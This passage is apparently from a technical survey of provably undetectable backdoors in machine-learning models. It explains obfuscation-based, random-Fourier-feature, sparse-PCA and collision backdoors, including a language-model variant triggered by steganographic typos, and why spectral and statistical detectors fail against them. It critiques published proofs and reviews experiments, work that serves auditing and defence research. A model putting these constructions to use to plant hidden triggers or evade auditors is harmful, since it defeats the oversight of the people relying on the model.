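Kalavasis and colleagues overcome this obstacle by placing a third circuit between the clean and backdoored ones. The third circuit contains a check that looks like the backdoor's, but no input can pass it. It therefore computes the same function as the clean circuit, so iO applies to that pair. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in one stored number.

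To make a backdoor undetectable, the attacker needs a check based on a problem that is hard on randomly chosen instances. Suppose the check is a logical formula, so that any solution activates the backdoor, and there is no backdoor if the formula has no solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution, the problem called satisfiability, appears to be hard in general, but nobody knows whether it is hard on randomly chosen instances. Hardness in general is not enough because a backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient distinguisher fails, and for any particular formula with a solution, a trivial distinguisher exists that has the solution written into it.

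Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator instead. This is a function, PRG, that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do. Let C be the clean circuit, and write a 2λ-bit number r into a new circuit C_r. The new circuit reads a candidate seed s and a signature σ from the low-order bits of the input, and treats the remaining bits w as the signed message:

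C_r(w, s, σ) = c if PRG(s) = r and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts,
C_r(w, s, σ) = C(w) otherwise.

Here c is the output the attacker wants, such as loan approval. To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret seed s* and sets r = PRG(s*). The backdoor key consists of s* and the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder writes s* and a signature of w into the input's low-order bits.

The proof of undetectability goes from the clean model to the backdoored one in two steps:

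1. **From iO(C) to iO(C_r) with a truly random r.** There are 2^(2λ) possible values of r, but PRG has only 2^λ seeds. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−λ), no seed produces r, so no input can pass the check. C_r then computes the same function as C, and iO makes the two indistinguishable.
2. **From a random r to r = PRG(s*).** Anyone who could efficiently notice this change could also break the generator. They would take a number that is either random or pseudorandom, write it into C_r, obfuscate the circuit, and see which case the result looks like.

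If λ = 128, the chance that some seed produces the random r is at most 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A distinguisher's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages in the two steps, which are both negligible.

The first step as published has a gap. The guarantee of iO covers only circuits of equal size, and C_r is larger than C. Honest suppliers must therefore pad their circuits with idle gates to the size of C_r before obfuscating them. The proof needs this padding, but Kalavasis and colleagues do not mention it.

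The signature is meant to provide non-replicability, since without it anyone who saw one triggered input could copy s* into others. Kalavasis and colleagues derive non-replicability directly from the security of signatures. Unforgeability stops outsiders from signing new inputs, but it is less clear that this satisfies the 2022 definition, because the proof for the plain signature backdoor replaces the verification key in the code, and obfuscation hides that key. Kalavasis and colleagues also call obfuscation essential because a reader would otherwise see the secret signing key, but their circuit contains only the public key.

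### From circuits back to networks

An honest supplier in this setting trains a network f, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but inserts the backdoor's check into the circuit just before obfuscating it. The final conversion cannot help the auditor, because both suppliers apply the same efficient procedure to their obfuscated circuits.

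The first conversion keeps k binary digits of each input coordinate. It requires f to be L-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input coordinate changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most Lδ. Dropping the remaining digits therefore changes the output by at most L/2^k.

Converting back is harder because extracting binary digits involves sudden jumps, and the networks in question compute continuous functions. The new network therefore evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the n-coordinate input and outputs the median. Each coordinate can lie too close to a jump in at most one copy, so the network extracts the digits correctly for at least n + 1 copies. Since these are a majority, the median lies within the range of their outputs.

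The error bound for this conversion assumes that neighboring inputs have similar outputs. The published proof also uses the bound next to a triggered input, where the assumption fails because changing one digit of the signature switches the backdoor off. The construction still works because a triggered input lies exactly on the grid of k-digit numbers. Every copy except the unshifted one therefore yields the correct digits, so the median is correct.

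The resulting theorem assumes that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for polynomial-size circuits exist. Under these assumptions, a supplier can add a backdoor to any trained Lipschitz network in polynomial time, whatever the training procedure. The backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to the honest pipeline. For any ε > 0, the supplier can make the trigger change each input coordinate by at most ε and bring the output within ε of c.

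The size of ε depends on how many spare bits the input has. With a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature, a trigger occupies 640 bits. It would fit in the lowest bits of about a fifth of the color values in a CIFAR-10 image. A loan application with ten numerical fields would need 64 spare bits in each, far more than a salary or a loan amount has.

### Language models

Text has no low-order bits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt, and an inverse that recovers it. They don't construct such a function, but they illustrate the idea with typos, where the normal spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1.

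The backdoored program contains two language models, one honest and one malicious. It extracts the hidden string from each prompt and applies PRG to it. If the result equals r, the malicious model answers; otherwise, the honest one does. If we also assume the steganographic function, the same two-step proof shows that this program is white-box undetectable among honestly obfuscated language models.

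The backdoor has no signature check, because the hidden string and the message occupy the same words and which part to sign is unclear. Anyone who can decode one triggered prompt learns s* and can reuse it. The typo scheme would also be conspicuous, since a 128-bit seed needs 128 words with a common misspelling, and a random seed would misspell about 64 of them. Kalavasis and colleagues note that a second language model could correct the typos before the prompt reaches the first, though they expect modified attacks could evade any particular fix.

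Padding also takes many more gates for language models than for classifiers. The backdoored program includes a second language model, so honest suppliers would have to add as many idle gates as a whole language model contains.

### What honest suppliers would have to do

The theorem covers any training procedure, but only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. Bogdanov and colleagues criticize this condition as contrived, because even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits written as neural networks. If the clean models used for comparison are ordinarily trained networks, the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

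Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good commercial reasons to obfuscate, and they compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code without the source. Companies do want to keep their code unreadable, but compiling a program does not make it indistinguishable from other programs that compute the same function. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to models that suppliers protect this way.

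Successful obfuscation is sometimes described as leaving a reader with roughly black-box access. This is the virtual black box property, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible to achieve in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) gives a supplier weaker protection. Anything a reader can efficiently learn from the obfuscated model, they could also have efficiently learned from any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Whether this is enough to protect a trade secret depends on the model.

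Inefficiency is a more immediate obstacle. The theorem guarantees only polynomial running time, which can still be far too long for any real computer. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on iO as inefficient in concrete terms and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether cruder obfuscation methods could yield a practical attack, and whether a cryptographic tool weaker than iO would be enough for white-box undetectability.

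Even if iO became practical, auditors could refuse any model they could not read. This would stop every backdoor of this kind but would also turn away honest suppliers who obfuscate. A less drastic policy would require the supplier to show a trusted third party the unobfuscated circuit and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. The third party could rerun the obfuscator, confirm that it produces the delivered model, and search the readable circuit for a check like the one in C_r. But if obfuscated models became normal and auditors had to accept them as delivered, no efficient analysis of the weights would reveal the backdoor unless it broke the generator or the obfuscator.

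### Models that only appear to generalize

*Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) had already combined iO with digital signatures for a different kind of deception. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, its malicious model fits the training data perfectly and misclassifies everything else, but is indistinguishable from a model that generalizes well.

An auditor with a few fresh labelled examples would expose this model, since it gets all of them wrong. The indistinguishability can therefore hold only against auditors who have no correctly labelled data beyond the training set, perhaps because the supplier controls all such data. Snoogle could not use this trick on the bank, which holds back labelled data of its own, but the obfuscated backdoor would pass the bank's test.

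## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of one-layer networks

The obfuscated backdoor is undetectable only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had described a backdoor that does not need this condition, for a training method that people use in practice. The method fills part of the network with random numbers. A dishonest trainer hides the backdoor by drawing those numbers from a different distribution, leaving the training data and the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

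### Learning over random features

The network has one hidden layer. The trainer fills the first layer with random weights and never adjusts them, so each hidden unit computes a fixed random function of the input, called a random feature. Training changes only the second layer, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Training is quick because the second layer is a linear classifier, and with enough random features the network can still learn complicated boundaries.

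Rahimi and Recht introduced the best-known version, random Fourier features, in 2007. For an input x with d coordinates, the i-th feature is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of gᵢ and x (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). The weight vector gᵢ consists of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. With m features, the classifier is

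h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)),

and training chooses the weights w.

The backdoored version changes only the distribution of the vectors gᵢ. The new distribution must be one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a Gaussian, but it must also let the key holder control all the features at once. The bank could prevent the change by supplying the random numbers itself.

### Gaussian pancakes

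The new distribution comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). Someone picks a secret direction s, a vector of length 1 in n-dimensional space, and publishes many pairs (y, z). Each y is a fresh Gaussian vector, and

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. If γ⟨y, s⟩ is 3.27 and e is 0.01, then z is 0.28. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y.

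The next step keeps only the pairs in which z is close to ½, then discards z. If z was independent of y, the remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Otherwise, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, such as −2.5 or 3.5, for every remaining vector y. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, 1/γ apart and perpendicular to s, which is why the distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes".

The dishonest trainer uses pancake vectors as the first-layer weights and keeps bk = γs as the backdoor key. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is then close to a half-integer for every feature.

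### Adding the key flips every cosine

To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds bk to the input, which adds ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ to the expression inside each cosine. The whole-number part of ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ has no effect because the cosine repeats. The extra half shifts the cosine by half a cycle, which flips its sign without changing its size.

If a feature's phase, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ, is 0.1, its value is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.809. If the inner product of gᵢ with the key is 3.5, adding the key to x changes the value to cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.809. Every other feature also changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the second-layer weights are. Adding the key a second time restores the original answer.

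In practice, the inner products are only approximately half-integers. If the one in the example were 3.51, the new value would be −0.771. If every inner product is within τ of a half-integer and the vector of second-layer weights has length 1, the new sum differs from the exact negative of the old one by at most 2πτ√m. The answer is therefore certain to flip if the old sum was further from zero than that.

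Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume a margin: for every valid input, the sum is at least 1/p(m) away from zero, for some fixed polynomial p. The trainer can make τ smaller than any chosen inverse power of d, and so can make the error smaller than the margin. The assumption cannot hold at every point of a connected region in which the classifier gives both answers, because the sum must pass through zero somewhere. The backdoor still works on all inputs that satisfy the assumption, and standard methods for finding adversarial examples can deal with inputs very near the boundary. Undetectability does not depend on this assumption.

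### What the theorem guarantees

The proof of undetectability requires γ to be at least 2√n, where n is the number of coordinates the key uses. A key that used all d coordinates would have length 2√d, about twice that of an input whose coordinates are typically around 1. Goldwasser and colleagues shorten the key by choosing n = d^(1/c) coordinates at random, for some constant c, and using pancakes only there. The other coordinates of each gᵢ are ordinary Gaussians. If d = 10,000 and c = 4, the trigger changes ten coordinates and has length 2√10, or about 6.3.

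For every data distribution and every constant c, random Fourier feature training has a backdoor whose trigger changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has length 2d^(1/(2c)) (Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper). Under the margin assumption, the trigger flips the answer on every valid input. Under a second assumption, about lattices, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even if the distinguisher also has the training data.

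A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The second assumption concerns two problems:

- **Gap shortest vector.** Decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length, or at least a polynomial factor longer than that length.
- **Shortest independent vectors.** Find n independent lattice vectors that are as short as possible, to within a polynomial factor.

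Goldwasser and colleagues assume that for at least one of these problems, no efficient quantum algorithm works on every lattice.

The proof is a reduction that turns a successful backdoor detector into an algorithm for both problems:

1. Take m vectors in n dimensions that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes. Place each one in the same n randomly chosen coordinates of a d-dimensional vector, and fill the other coordinates with Gaussian numbers.
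2. Use the results as first-layer weights, draw the phases, train the second layer as usual, and run the detector. Its verdict on the network also identifies the vectors.
3. Use this test to solve continuous learning with errors, by keeping the pairs whose z is close to ½ and testing what remains.
4. Apply the result of *Continuous LWE*, by which any efficient algorithm for that problem yields an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

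Step 2 does not use the key and can train the second layer with any efficient method. The theorem therefore also covers methods designed to make linear classifiers provably robust.

The last step makes the guarantee unusually strong, because even a detector that works only on randomly generated networks would yield an algorithm that solves the lattice problems for the hardest lattices. Bruna and colleagues originally studied the problem in the hope of finding new quantum algorithms for lattices. They knew of algorithms for problems that include theirs, or nearly include it, but none had improved on the best lattice algorithms.

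Their reduction left open whether an ordinary computer could also use such a detector against lattices. In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022), Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that it could, by starting from ordinary learning with errors, a problem behind much lattice-based encryption. Researchers have since built public-key encryption directly on Gaussian pancakes, according to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), so cryptographers have reasons unrelated to backdoors to attack the assumption.

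Van Harskamp overstates the evidence when he describes distinguishing pancakes from Gaussian vectors as a problem believed to be NP-hard. He cites a result that finding shortest vectors is NP-hard, but the reduction starts from approximating them to within a polynomial factor. Complexity theorists do not expect such loose approximation to be NP-hard, but they believe it is hard because decades of attempts have not produced an efficient algorithm.

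### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies more than expected. They work against many backdoors made by tampering with training data, because the tampered examples tend to stand out along one direction. An auditor could likewise measure the variance of first-layer weights in every direction and look for an outlier.

Pancakes have almost exactly the same variance as Gaussian vectors in every direction, including the secret direction s. Along s, the layers follow a bell curve. If n = 10, they are about 0.16 apart, which is so small compared with the width of the curve that the mean and variance barely differ from those of a Gaussian.

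An auditor can detect the layers only by testing a direction very close to the true key. Suppose the auditor guesses a key v and computes the average of cos(2π⟨gᵢ, v⟩) over all the features. The average is close to −1 if the network is backdoored and v is the true key, and close to 0 if the network is clean. If n = 10 and the guess is 3° off but has the right component along the true key, the average is about −0.11. At 6° off, it is about −0.0002, which is too small to distinguish from noise unless the network has many millions of features.

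The backdoor is statistically detectable because an auditor with unlimited time could try every direction. But as n grows, the tolerated error shrinks and the number of directions to try grows exponentially.

The reduction implies that any efficient spectral method that found these backdoors would also solve the lattice problems. Other evidence of hardness does not depend on lattices. Before Bruna and colleagues proved their result, other researchers had shown that algorithms relying only on averages over the samples need superpolynomial work on closely related problems.

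More elaborate statistics do work, but they take a lot of computation. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) solves continuous learning with errors in n dimensions by fitting polynomials of degree proportional to γ², which takes time n^(O(γ²)). The analysis fixes the noise at 0.001 and shows that no algorithm can do much better if ordinary learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. If the same scaling applies when γ = 2√n, as in the backdoor, the exponent is proportional to n. This is why the key has to be long. A shorter key would make the trigger less conspicuous, but it would also put the layers further apart, making them easier to detect.

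### A weaker version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, based on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The proof of the Fourier result uses only the lattice assumption, although some later papers wrongly say it is based on sparse PCA.

The second construction replaces the cosine with a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The honest trainer draws Gaussian vectors gᵢ. The classifier averages the features max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only part of the classifier that depends on the data.

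The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector ν of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates, then draws the weights from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 + θ along ν and variance 1 in all perpendicular directions. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to the input, where λ is greater than 1/θ. This spreads out the inner products of the weights with the input, and because the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average ReLU output rises above the threshold. The backdoor can only change the network's output from −1 to +1.

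Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting this extra variance when ν is unknown. Its presumed hardness is based on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random graphs in which each pair of nodes is connected with probability ½. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether someone has added all the missing connections within a secret group of nodes, if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. Brennan and Bresler showed that an efficient detector for sparse PCA, in a suitable range of parameters, would refute the conjecture.

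This gives a weaker guarantee than the lattice assumption does. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the distinguishing advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

An auditor can exploit this weakness by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The backdoor raises the expected total by θm, while the total's standard deviation is about √(2md). If m = d, this test has an advantage of roughly 0.28θ. Since λ must exceed 1/θ, a trigger of polynomial length requires θ to be at least an inverse polynomial, so the advantage cannot be negligible. An auditor with enough networks from the same supplier could detect the difference.

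The published claim also allows θ to remain constant while m grows in proportion to d and k stays below √d. The backdoor is easy to detect in that range. Let d and m both be one million, k = 32 and θ = 1, and let the nonzero coordinates of ν have equal size. The auditor computes the variance of the weights attached to each input coordinate. This variance is about 1.031 for coordinates in the key and about 1 for the others, where the standard error is 0.0014. The variances for the key's coordinates are therefore 22 standard errors too high.

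The trainer could reduce θ to about 0.045 so that the excess is only one standard error, but the trigger would have to be at least 22 times as long as the input, which has length 1 in this construction. Adding any vector that long makes the average feature about 22 times as large, so an outsider could cross the threshold without knowing ν.

Even without a backdoor, the ReLU classifier is of little use, because with many features the average approaches ‖x‖/√(2π), so the output depends on little more than the length of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimize this construction and present it to show that their approach is general.

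Van Harskamp tested the backdoor on classifying whether a point lies inside a circle. The clean model was right 54.62% of the time and the backdoored one 52.83%. The trigger reduced the backdoored model's accuracy to 45.30%, but random noise reduced it further, to 43.38%. His experiment therefore gives no evidence that the trigger had any effect beyond that of random noise.

### One layer and a key that leaks

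The proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer and an untrained first layer. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts every layer. A small adjustment is enough to stop the trigger from reliably reversing the sign of a Fourier feature. In the example with a key of length 6.3, moving gᵢ by 0.04 in the direction of the key changes their inner product by about 0.25. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor can be made to survive further training.

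The backdoor is also easy to replicate, unlike the signature-based one. Every triggered input is x + bk, so a customer who buys one cleaned profile can subtract the original to obtain the key and then clean profiles for anyone else.

They could also prove to the bank that the backdoor exists. The bank would compute the inner product of the key with each first-layer weight vector and see that every product is close to a half-integer. For a network with 1,200 features, a tolerance of 0.001 and a key chosen without looking at the weights, the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.002 to the power of 1,200. A single leaked pair of inputs is therefore enough to detect the backdoor.

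The key may give little advantage, since Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples without it.

### The Fourier backdoor in code

Van Harskamp also implemented the Fourier backdoor, again for classifying points as inside or outside a circle. The clean model was 99.36% accurate and the backdoored one 99.31%. Adding the key reduced accuracy to 6.62%, while adding random noise reduced it to 50.19%. He did not test any detectors. The inputs had only two coordinates, so an auditor could have plotted the first-layer weights and seen that they lie in layers.

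In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published a larger implementation in Python with standard numerical libraries. Their main model had 64 input coordinates, 1,200 features and a key with ten nonzero coordinates. They trained the second layer on 6,000 examples. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

At first, the key changed the model's answer on 86.9% of inputs. Their program had used the loosest tolerance that met one of the lemma's conditions, so the inner products could be up to about 0.1 from a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.001, the success rate rose to between 99.8% and 99.9%, depending on how they sampled the weights. They repeated the experiment at ten settings, with 64 to 128 input coordinates and 5 to 40 nonzero coordinates in the key. At the tighter tolerance, the key worked on at least 99.9% of inputs in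 all ten.

The real key almost always changes the answer, while a random fake key changed it about 49% of the time, as one would expect in any network of this kind, clean or backdoored. If the fake key is as long as the real one, its inner product with each gᵢ varies by several whole units. This gives every cosine an essentially random phase, so the answer has about a 50% chance of changing.

Collins and colleagues compared the backdoored model with a clean one in six ways. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of a difference.

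| Test | What it examines | Result at the looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether first-layer weights follow the standard normal distribution | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | Whether first-layer weights are normally distributed | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Whether the weights vary unusually in some direction | No outliers |
| Score distribution | The sums whose signs give the answers | p = 0.081 |
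| Base rate | How often the model gives each answer | p = 0.737 |
| Margin shape | Distances from the decision boundary, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

None of the tests found a difference at either tolerance. These results confirm that the backdoor evades some standard statistics, but they are little evidence of whether continuous learning with errors is hard. The first three tests measure individual weights and variances, which pancakes match almost exactly, so they would fail even if someone had a fast algorithm for finding the key. The last three measure only ordinary behavior, which the change of distribution hardly affects.

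Collins and colleagues also ran their tests on pairs of clean models to check that the tests were powerful enough. They argue that a powerful test should have found differences between these models, because two independently drawn models are never identical. But clean models all come from the same distribution, so a sound test should rarely report a difference between them. This comparison therefore measures false alarms, and to measure power they would have needed to run the tests on a backdoor known to be detectable.

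They also expected detection to become easier as the key used a larger share of the input coordinates, but they found no such trend. The 2022 proof suggests that detection should instead become harder, because the number of nonzero coordinates in the key is the dimension of the underlying lattice problem.

This dimension is also the main reason the experiment cannot test the theorem. A ten-dimensional lattice problem is trivial for a laptop, and a 40-dimensional one is still easy. At these sizes, the reduction gives no protection, although the known statistical tests may still fail. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results are not evidence that such sizes are secure.

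No experiment at a fixed size can confirm a claim about what happens as n grows, but experiments could provide evidence against it, for example if a detector's running time grew only slowly as the key gained nonzero coordinates. Cryptographers choose key lengths by running the best known attacks at increasing sizes and extrapolating the running time. Doing the same here would require attacks aimed at the pancakes, such as lattice reduction algorithms, which search for short lattice vectors. Collins and colleagues did not test any such attacks.

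## Deep networks whose backdoor leaves almost no statistical trace

The Fourier backdoor works only in networks with one hidden layer, an auditor with unlimited time could find it, and outsiders can outdo the key holder. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that avoids all three problems for a family of deep networks. The dishonest trainer again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated, and otherwise trains the network honestly. But this backdoor lets the key holder change the input while keeping the output almost the same, rather than reverse the model's answer.

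### Three constraints on the network

The networks have the form M(x) = g(Ax), where x is an input with n coordinates, A is the weight matrix of the first layer, and g is everything after it.

The matrix A has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m. The trainer draws every entry from the standard normal distribution, then freezes the layer during training. Random matrices are commonly used to compress data because they roughly preserve distances. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees this for any set of points fixed before the matrix is drawn, unless the set is enormous.

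The rest of the network, g, must be bi-Lipschitz. This means that there are positive numbers α and β such that

α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

for all u and v, so g can neither stretch a distance by more than a factor β nor shrink it by more than a factor 1/α. An ordinary ReLU breaks this rule because it sends every negative number to zero. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01, obeys it. The later weight matrices may keep or increase the number of coordinates but not reduce it. This excludes ordinary classifiers, whose last layer squeezes everything into one score per class. The natural application is an embedding model, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that other programs can measure how similar two inputs are.

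Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, like the pixels of an 8-bit image. Without this constraint, anyone could do what the key holder does. Since A has more columns than rows, an outsider could find a nonzero vector v with Av = 0 by solving linear equations, and adding v to an input would leave the output exactly the same. If the inputs were integers of any size, the outsider could scale v up until rounding it to whole numbers hardly mattered.

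### A change with almost no effect on the output

The backdoor key is a vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1 and for which Az is almost zero. For every input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and because g stretches distances by at most β, M(x + z) is close to M(x).

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as a change that alters the correct answer, as a person would judge it, but not the model's answer. With the backdoors in the earlier sections, a small change instead flips the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that a model hardened against small perturbations agreed with people on only 60% of the invariance-based examples made by a program and 12% of those made by hand.

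Bogdanov and colleagues use a weaker definition of a collision, which counts any two different inputs with nearly identical outputs, even if a person would see no difference between the inputs. Adding z to an image changes each pixel by one grey level out of 256. Nobody would notice this, and a good embedding's output should barely change. But the key holder can also add 50z, which moves the output at most 50 times as far. This covers the image in static, yet the model's output remains almost identical to its output for the clean image.

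These collisions can cause false negatives and false positives in systems that rely on embeddings. Suppose a lender compresses several thousand figures from a client's accounts into an embedding and compares it with last year's to detect changes. A client with the key could move every figure up or down by 50, following the signs in z, and the comparison would show almost no change. However, the client could not choose a new output, and each input x has only one line of such variations (x + z, x + 2z and so on).

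### Backdoor strength

To measure what the key is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues use two distances. The first, δ₀, bounds the distance between M(x) and M(x + z) for every input x. The other, δ₁, is a distance that outsiders can't reach: no efficient algorithm that has the full description of the model can find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The strength of the backdoor is

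δ₁ / δ₀.

If the key holder's collisions are always within 0.001 and no outsider can get within 0.1, the strength is 100. By this measure, they put the strength of the 2022 Fourier backdoor below one.

Their main result, Theorem 7, concerns networks in which m grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, but more slowly than n itself. An efficient trainer can plant a backdoor in any such network so that

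- the total variation distance between the full descriptions of honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor;
- the strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α), if standard lattice problems are hard.

Each layer of leaky ReLUs with the usual constant of 0.01 may multiply the ratio β/α by 100, and so divide the guaranteed strength by 100. The factor 2^(n/m) can still outweigh this loss. For example, if m = √n and the network has n^(1/4) layers, the guaranteed strength grows exponentially in √n.

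A high strength means that the key holder's collisions are extremely close, but many systems would accept looser ones, which outsiders can find. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple method that takes a random v with Av = 0, stretches it to fill the permitted range and rounds it. With 8-bit pixels and the paper's settings, the rounded vector changes a typical pixel by about 38 grey levels but moves the first layer's output less than 1% as far as an unrelated change of that size would. If a system treats embeddings this close as a match, anyone can fool it, and having the key gives little extra advantage.

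### How much compression the guarantee needs

With constants and logarithms dropped, two compression ratios give the following.

| n/m | Distance, √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Numbers left from a 224 × 224 color image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | About 1 million | About 7,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 10^3,010 | 15 |

At a distance of 0.22, even an auditor with unlimited computing power who is given a clean or a backdoored network at random would guess correctly at most 61% of the time. A distance of 0.01 lowers this limit to 50.5%, but the network must then represent an entire image with 15 numbers.

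The strength guarantee is also weak at the lower ratio. For this image size, √(nm) is about 34,000, which reduces the factor of a million to about 31. One layer of leaky ReLUs could reduce it to below one. The theorem would then no longer guarantee a strong backdoor, though the backdoor might still be strong in practice.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the distance can't be much smaller than √(m/n), using the sum-of-squares test that works against the 2022 ReLU backdoor. The squared weights of an honest matrix add up to mn on average. Every row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component along z, which lowers the expected sum by about m. The sum's standard deviation is about √(2mn), so the test has an advantage of roughly 0.28√(m/n), or 0.06 when n/m = 20 and 0.003 when n/m = 10,000.

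These advantages are small but not negligible. To be right 98% of the time, an auditor would need about 640 independent networks from the same trainer at the lower ratio and 320,000 at the higher one. This backdoor is therefore not white-box undetectable by the strict 2022 definition, which the Fourier backdoor meets if its lattice assumption holds.

### Choosing the key before the matrix

When m = 1, the matrix is a list of n numbers, and finding a key means splitting the list into two groups with almost equal sums. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) study this problem and the version with many rows in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*. Finding a nearly perfect split of a long list is very hard, but making a list that has one is easy if you choose the groups first.

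The dishonest trainer tosses n coins to get z, then draws every row of A from the Gaussian distribution restricted to vectors whose inner product with z is at most κ√n in absolute value, for some tiny κ. This distribution is simple enough to sample directly.

The resulting matrix is not exactly Gaussian, because a matrix that more keys fit has more chances of being drawn. If N(A) is the number of keys that fit A, the backdoored density is the honest density multiplied by N(A) and rescaled. Suppose that half of all matrices had one key and the other half had three. The dishonest trainer would then produce the second kind 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the total variation distance would be 0.25. If the two kinds had 99 and 101 keys, the distance would be only 0.005.

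Most of the proof therefore consists of showing that N(A) varies little from one matrix to another. The average number of keys is 2ⁿqᵐ, where q ≈ 0.8κ is the probability that a standard normal number lands within κ of zero. If κ is a suitable constant multiple of 2^(−n/m), this average is large. Bogdanov and colleagues then bound the second moment:

E[N²] / E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/n) log(n/m) + e^(−Ω(m))).

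The total variation distance is at most about the square root of the excess over 1, which is where √(m/n) comes from.

Cryptographers have long built hash functions with hidden keys of this kind, but those use modular arithmetic, in which the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Neural networks use real numbers, and similar inputs give similar outputs. The variation in N(A) comes mainly from pairs of candidate keys that are almost perpendicular, rather than from pairs that are nearly identical, because almost perpendicular pairs are vastly more numerous, even though the correlation within each is weak.

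### Where learning with errors comes in

Because g cannot shrink distances by much, an outsider who finds a collision between x₁ and x₂ also finds a nonzero integer vector, x = x₁ − x₂, for which Ax is close to zero. The strength guarantee therefore depends on the claim that no efficient algorithm can find such an x.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan derive this claim directly from worst-case lattice problems. The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues has a shorter derivation from continuous learning with errors, the problem behind the Fourier backdoor. Take the columns of A as that problem's Gaussian vectors, and b₁, …, bₙ as the numbers published with them. Anyone who can find x can tell whether these numbers are random or depend on the secret vector s by computing

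b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ (mod 1).

If they depend on s, this sum equals a multiple of ⟨s, Ax⟩ plus a small error, so it is close to zero because Ax is. If they are random, the sum is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test requires x to have integer entries so that the whole numbers discarded by "mod 1" stay whole when multiplied by xᵢ.

The hardness result is about honest matrices, but the outsider attacks a backdoored one. A small total variation distance between the two distributions is not enough to extend the result to backdoored matrices. If the distance is 0.01, an attack could succeed on 1% of backdoored matrices and never on an honest one. The proof therefore uses Rényi divergence, a stricter measure that is also small here. This implies that an attack with success probability p on backdoored matrices succeeds on honest ones with probability close to p² or more, which is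 non-negligible if p is.

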